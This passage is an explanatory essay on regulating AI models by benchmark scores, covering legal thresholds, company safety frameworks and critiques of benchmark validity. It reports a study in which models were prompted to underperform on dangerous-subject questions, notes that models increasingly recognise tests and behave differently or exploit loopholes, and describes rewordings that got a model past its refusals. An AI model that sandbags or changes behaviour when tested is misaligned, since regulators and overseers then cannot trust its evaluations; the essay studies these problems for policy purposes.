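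California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to use much the same criteria.

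Revenue roughly indicates whether a company can afford these duties, but it is a very poor guide to what the company's models can do. A small company with an unusually capable model would escape the heavier requirements.

### What companies commit themselves to

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks that state when a model needs extra precautions. The best-known frameworks define these thresholds by describing what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, for example, depends on whether a model could give novices meaningful help, which the company's staff have to infer from scores and other evidence.

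| Rule or policy | What triggers the extra duties | Role of benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | One possible way to judge capabilities, with no test or score named |
| EU Code of Practice | A model in the Act's systemic-risk class | One kind of evidence, and a possible reason for less testing |
| California and New York laws | Compute above 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | None fixed by law |
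| Company frameworks | Mostly capabilities described in words | Evidence for a judgement by the company, with a few numerical thresholds |

At least two of the twelve companies have committed to specific numbers. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, said in 2024 that it would begin a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored above 50% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. In August 2025, xAI set limits on its models' behaviour instead of their capabilities. The models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

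Like Vanschoren's first tier, Magic's threshold determines when to start looking for dangers. A score of 51% doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. An outsider could check whether Magic had kept its promise by running LiveCodeBench. It is much harder to check a company's judgment that its model wouldn't give novices "meaningful" help.

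## Is it unscientific to regulate by capability scores?

A legal threshold is a decision, and no experiment can show that a decision is true or false. Experiments can test the claims behind it, such as the claim that models above the threshold are more likely to help someone build a weapon. Critics who call such rules unscientific may have any of four complaints in mind:

- Nobody has a causal theory of why models pass or fail the test.
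- Nobody has checked whether the scores predict what happens outside the test.
- The people who report the scores don't say how uncertain they are.
- No possible observation could prove the claim wrong.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) complain mainly about the missing theory. They work in computer science and law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

In politics, people more often complain that there is no evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples from the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. SB 1047 didn't rely on benchmark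 scores, but the complaint applies equally to rules that do.

Benchmark papers often don't report how uncertain their scores are, although a basic margin of error takes a minute to calculate. Few of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Claims that nothing could refute are harder to deal with. Developers have often said they couldn't rule out that a model would help novices make a weapon. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried, so the absence of attacks is only weak evidence against the statement. But a trial can refute some claims about dangerous capabilities. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, showed that experts had greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI.

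### Passing a test without knowing why

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that regulators who approve models because of benchmark results will certify unsafe ones. Their reasons are that nobody understands what inside a model produces its answers, and that without this understanding, a model's behaviour in a test guarantees nothing about its behaviour in use.

They contrast this with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers at 100 km/h, it should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers know how speed and construction affect the damage. Tasks have no such dependable order of difficulty for AI models. Bengio and colleagues call the models' capabilities "jagged", because leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in an image.

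Small changes in the wording of requests can change a model's safety score. Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark called AIRBench and put each one to 11 models in 20 slightly different wordings. Another model judged whether the 35,200 answers were refusals. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points with the wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by 20. Qwen2-7B explained how to smuggle cocaine when the request followed one introductory sentence but refused when it followed another. Chance alone doesn't explain the variation, because typically about a quarter of the pairs of wordings they compared gave significantly different results, and chance would produce only about 5%.

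The experiment measured refusals, so it is evidence about safeguards, not capability. The models were also small, at most 70 billion parameters. But a 5-point range understates the problem for refusals, because someone who wants a forbidden answer can try all 20 wordings. If a model refused 90% of the time and each wording were an independent attempt, it would refuse all 20 versions of only 12% of requests. For capability, testers can reduce the effect of wording by averaging scores over many versions, or they can report the best score if they want to know what an attacker could get.

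Regulators can sometimes manage without a full theory, and having one isn't always enough. Engineers understood collisions well in 2012, when the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Most of the first cars it tested did badly, although similar cars had been doing well in the older frontal test.

Medicine is a better comparison. Drug regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a drug works, even though nobody can trace every step from the drug to the stroke it prevents. Blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, meaning a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, and regulators accept it because many trials have shown that treatments that lower it also prevent strokes.

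Some patients died because doctors relied on a plausible theory without such trials. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

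A developer could make the same mistake with a benchmark. Suppose that, across many models, virology scores rise and fall with the amount of help novices get. If the developer then trained a model to answer those questions wrongly, its score would fall, but novices might get just as much help as before. To validate the score, researchers would have to show that changing it also changes how much help novices get, or at least that the relation holds for models trained in different ways.

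The medical comparison is therefore a reply to the demand for a complete theory, but it makes the lack of validation look more serious. In biology, even the two large laboratory trials a year that Righetti proposes would produce only ten results in five years. If benchmark scores and uplift had a correlation of 0.6 across those ten trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so researchers might still be unable to rule out that the scores don't predict uplift at all.

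Medicine also has a procedure for using surrogates before they are fully validated. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and can require the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. In 2008 it approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed tumour growth. It revoked that approval in 2011, after further trials failed to show that patients lived longer. Lawmakers could similarly treat a capability threshold as a provisional rule with a deadline for testing it.

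### Tests that companies compete on

Even a well-validated test can lose its value once money depends on the result. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues argue this in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 publications. They work at the European Commission's research service but don't speak for the Commission. They argue that companies use high scores to attract customers and investors, and can raise scores without making a model better at the skill the test is named after. A regulator who relies on the same scores will be misled too.

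In 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about exaggerated claims for AI, tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

A model can also get a good score for the wrong reason without anyone trying to cheat. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to look for the drain. When researchers removed those images, its performance fell by more than 20%.

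The review shows that such faults exist, but not how common they are, because its search was unlikely to find benchmarks that work. Eriksson and colleagues followed citations from the article by Raji and colleagues about benchmarks with overly broad names, and kept only publications mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks.

Commercial competition encourages developers to score high, so general benchmarks are more likely to overstate a model's abilities than understate them. Regulators who used inflated scores would impose extra duties on some models that didn't need them. Developers have less reason to score high on tests of dangerous capabilities, because few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of viruses and a high score can bring restrictions. In a 2024 study, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while doing as well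 as before on harmless ones. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation could try to produce the same pattern.

The usual reply is that regulators can use private tests and keep renewing them. A developer can't train a model on questions the developer has never seen, and old answers are useless on new questions. This would deal with much of the cheating, but independent researchers can't look for errors in questions they can't see. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench because it was public. Running the test on a developer's own computers may also reveal the questions to that developer. A regulator could keep each set private while it is in use and publish it afterwards, so that others could at least check past decisions. The regulator would still have the problem of comparing scores from different sets.

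Eriksson and colleagues know about these remedies but are unsure how well they work. They conclude that benchmarks can't be the only or even the main source of assurance about safety. They also warn against trusting a benchmark just because many people cite it. This warning is a problem for the formula Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU, which requires benchmarks to be public and widely accepted. Both requirements make results easier for others to check, but public questions are also the easiest to train on, and a benchmark's popularity may have little to do with its quality.

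### How many questions cover the risks in the law?

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) raises a simpler objection. The EU's rules for the most advanced models address certain severe risks, but the benchmarks developers usually report contain almost no questions about those risks. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a developer has assessed the risks.

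They collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and compared them with the capabilities and behaviours listed in the EU's Code of Practice. Experts classified a sample of 597 questions by hand. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts more than two other models did, so it classified the full set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

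| Capability listed in the Code of Practice | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research and development | 0 |

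More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact. Many of these were ordinary exam questions, where a wrong answer may just reflect a gap in the model's knowledge.

The low counts depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics, and none of their six benchmarks was designed to test hacking or knowledge of weapons. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using them. Adding the published version of WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, would have raised the combined count for weapons and hacking from 48 to about 3,700.

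The number of questions is also a poor measure of how well a test covers a risk. The benchmarks have 171,846 questions on the capabilities and tendencies that Prandi and colleagues associate with manipulation, but only 642 test manipulation itself. Nearly all the questions are about related matters such as hallucination and bias. A single attempt to take over a simulated company network can also reveal more about hacking ability than hundreds of exam questions.

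Prandi and colleagues say they chose the benchmarks that companies most often disclose, apart from one newer test added for comparison. They acknowledge that developers also commission confidential tests, but point out that the public can't use those to hold anyone to account. Their main conclusion, that widely used public benchmarks aren't enough on their own to show compliance, is sound. The Code of Practice doesn't claim that they are, since it also accepts other kinds of evidence.

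The objection is stronger against the proposed EU formula, whose trial used only general tests. Defenders of the formula could reply that capabilities tend to rise together, but this correlation mainly helps to identify models far behind the frontier.

### Does the risk belong to the model or to its use?

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* makes a deeper objection to assessing models at all. They argue that whether an output is harmful depends on who uses it and for what. A model may write the same marketing email for a user who will send it to customers and for one who will use it to lure people to a fake website, without any information to distinguish them. If the harm depends on information the model doesn't have, no test of the model alone can measure it. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in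 the filters that email services already use.

This view leads to rules about uses, and Stanovsky and colleagues propose a two-tier system of such rules. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, would need a human overseer and audits of what the AI system actually does. Lower-risk applications, such as summarising text, would need only warnings and disclaimers, much as American law requires labels on hazardous household products. Regulators would classify applications rather than models, so they wouldn't have to keep up with new models.

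For many harms, it is better to regulate how AI is used. If a company uses AI to select job applicants, it knows how it uses the results and can check whether they are fair. A regulator can learn far more from the company's decisions than from the model's score on a bias benchmark.

However, some harms don't come from an application that anyone could license or inspect. A person who wants to make a biological weapon won't follow rules that require registration and human oversight for high-risk uses. Making the weapon is already illegal, so another rule about that use would add little. If the developer has published the model, the attacker can run it privately, where nobody else can control how it is used. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an even clearer case, because it happened during a developer's own tests, before a law that covered only finished applications would have applied.

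For such harms, the developer may be the only one who can act in time. A few developers are also easier to supervise than millions of users. This makes the model a practical place to intervene, even if risk isn't a property of the model. Prandi and colleagues note that developers following the Code of Practice must already consider the setting as well as the model's capabilities and tendencies. Narayanan and Kapoor also think tests are useful as early warning of what attackers might be able to do.

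### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Bengio and colleagues say these tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. They warn that the tests could also miss dangerous capabilities, because models have become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

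A test that doesn't reliably predict risk may still help in judging it. The evidence behind the statement dates from before December 2025, so it doesn't include the laboratory trial of novices or most of the comparisons with real programming. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so people with quite different views on regulation contributed.

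Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may commit them to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Casper and colleagues respond to this dilemma by distinguishing two types of rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a model, for example by forbidding its release. Process rules limit how the developer goes about it, for example by requiring registration, risk assessments or incident reports. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

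The space shuttle Challenger shows how a good safety record can mislead. It had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight. Similarly, a few years without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence against a small but serious yearly risk.

Waiting also doesn't guarantee useful data. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that a basic measurement problem could undermine the new laws on reporting AI incidents. A count of incidents means little unless people know how much the systems are used. If incidents involving high-scoring models double while their use triples, the rate has fallen by a third. To find out whether scores predict harm, researchers will need usage figures, which companies seldom publish.

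Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. But it doesn't show that any particular threshold is good, because someone with a financial interest in delay may still be right that a test is poor.

The best argument for using scores before anyone has validated them is that they can help a regulator decide which models to examine closely, even if they don't measure risk. Suppose that 100 new models come out in a year, that five of them are dangerous, and that the regulator can examine only ten. If it chose at random, it would find one dangerous model every two years on average. If it chose the ten with the highest scores, and these included four of the five dangerous models, it would find four in one year. The score would be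 a bad estimate of how dangerous each model was, since six of the ten would be harmless, but the regulator would find eight times as many dangerous models as it would by choosing at random.

This defence still needs some evidence that scores are related to danger, because otherwise regulating by score would be no better than choosing models at random. But that is a much weaker requirement than a reliable way to convert scores into probabilities of harm. General benchmarks probably meet the weaker requirement for misuse that takes advanced skills, since a model needs considerable ability to help with such misuse.

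### Does the same defence cover exemptions?

Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on compute and cost on similar grounds. They agree that these are poor proxies for risk, but think a poorly placed threshold does practically negligible harm for process rules, because it just means some companies do more paperwork than the regulator intended. This accounts for harmless models above the threshold, but every threshold also exempts the models below it, and some of those may be dangerous.

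The two errors can have very different costs. Suppose that a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities costs $1 million, that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage on average, and that testing such a model would lead to precautions that prevent a tenth of this damage. Testing a harmless model then wastes $1 million, while exempting a dangerous one loses $1 billion. Exemption saves money overall only if fewer than one in 1,000 exempted models is dangerous. In the earlier screening example with a base rate of 5%, about six in 1,000 exempted models were dangerous, six times too many. These numbers are invented, but the potential damage from a dangerous model could easily be thousands of times the cost of testing it.

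A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, since testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do. A general score may also be unrelated to the danger, as with a protein model that could be dangerous even though it can't answer exam questions. The argument for using scores to impose duties therefore doesn't automatically justify using them to remove duties.

No regulator could examine every model in depth, however, so any workable system has to exempt most of them. A model that scores far below the frontier on general tests is very unlikely to give useful help with a sophisticated attack, so exempting it is reasonable unless its training or uses are unusual. The hard cases are models just below a threshold and models that developers want to test less because they score no higher than their predecessors. The Code of Practice can allow this reduced testing.

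It would be safer for a regulator to exempt a model only if the upper end of its score's margin of error is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 55% on a test with 198 questions, and a model gets 50%. Its margin of error is about 7 points, so its true success rate could be as high as 57%, and it wouldn't be exempt. This rule would account for chance, but not for poor elicitation or deliberate failure. For those, the regulator would need to see how hard the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and to reconsider the exemption if the model later showed abilities its score hadn't suggested.

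### Governing by inquiry

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that better tests alone won't be enough. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be judged work to improve the measurement instead of the thing it represents. Volkswagen did this deliberately when it wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. Gasser and colleagues expect every AI benchmark to lose its value in a similar way, and want institutions that plan for this.

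Most current AI models have parameters that stay fixed during a test, so the claim that they absorb its lessons while taking it is exaggerated. But developers do train later models with the results in mind, and some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, so the underlying problem is real.

Their proposal has three parts. The first is "reflexive oversight", or regularly checking whether the test still measures what it was meant to. The second is to use several measures that can expose one another's faults, without combining them into a single score. The third is to study why tests fail as well as replacing them. For example, if a benchmark saturates suddenly, or if scores rise but results in real work don't, a regulator should find out what happened before ordering a harder version.

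Gasser and colleagues say that gains in one area don't reliably predict performance in another. This objection to single scores is stronger for safety than for capability. Scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning usually rise together, so averaging them loses fairly little information. Scores for bias, refusal and deception often don't agree, so an average could hide a serious weakness behind several good results.

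Gasser and colleagues' most practical suggestion is a sunset clause, under which a benchmark would lose its official status unless somebody showed that it was still valid. They also want independent reviews by evaluators with different incentives, and a body whose main job is to evaluate the tests. They draw a comparison with the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror had the wrong shape when NASA launched it in 1990. The instruments that had confirmed the shape were faulty, and nobody had made an effective independent check. Similarly, a second laboratory that repeats a developer's test with the same questions and software may repeat the developer's mistakes.

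Such a body would also need better information about what happens after models are released. Without it, reviewers could find contamination or faulty questions in a test but could not tell whether its scores still predicted harm. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report, which found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped.

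They don't say what should happen to a developer's legal duties if a benchmark expires before anyone has a replacement. If the duties expired too, a developer could gain from letting its test questions leak. Keeping the duties in force until a new test is ready would remove that incentive, but some developers would have to take expensive precautions because of a test everyone knew was out of date.
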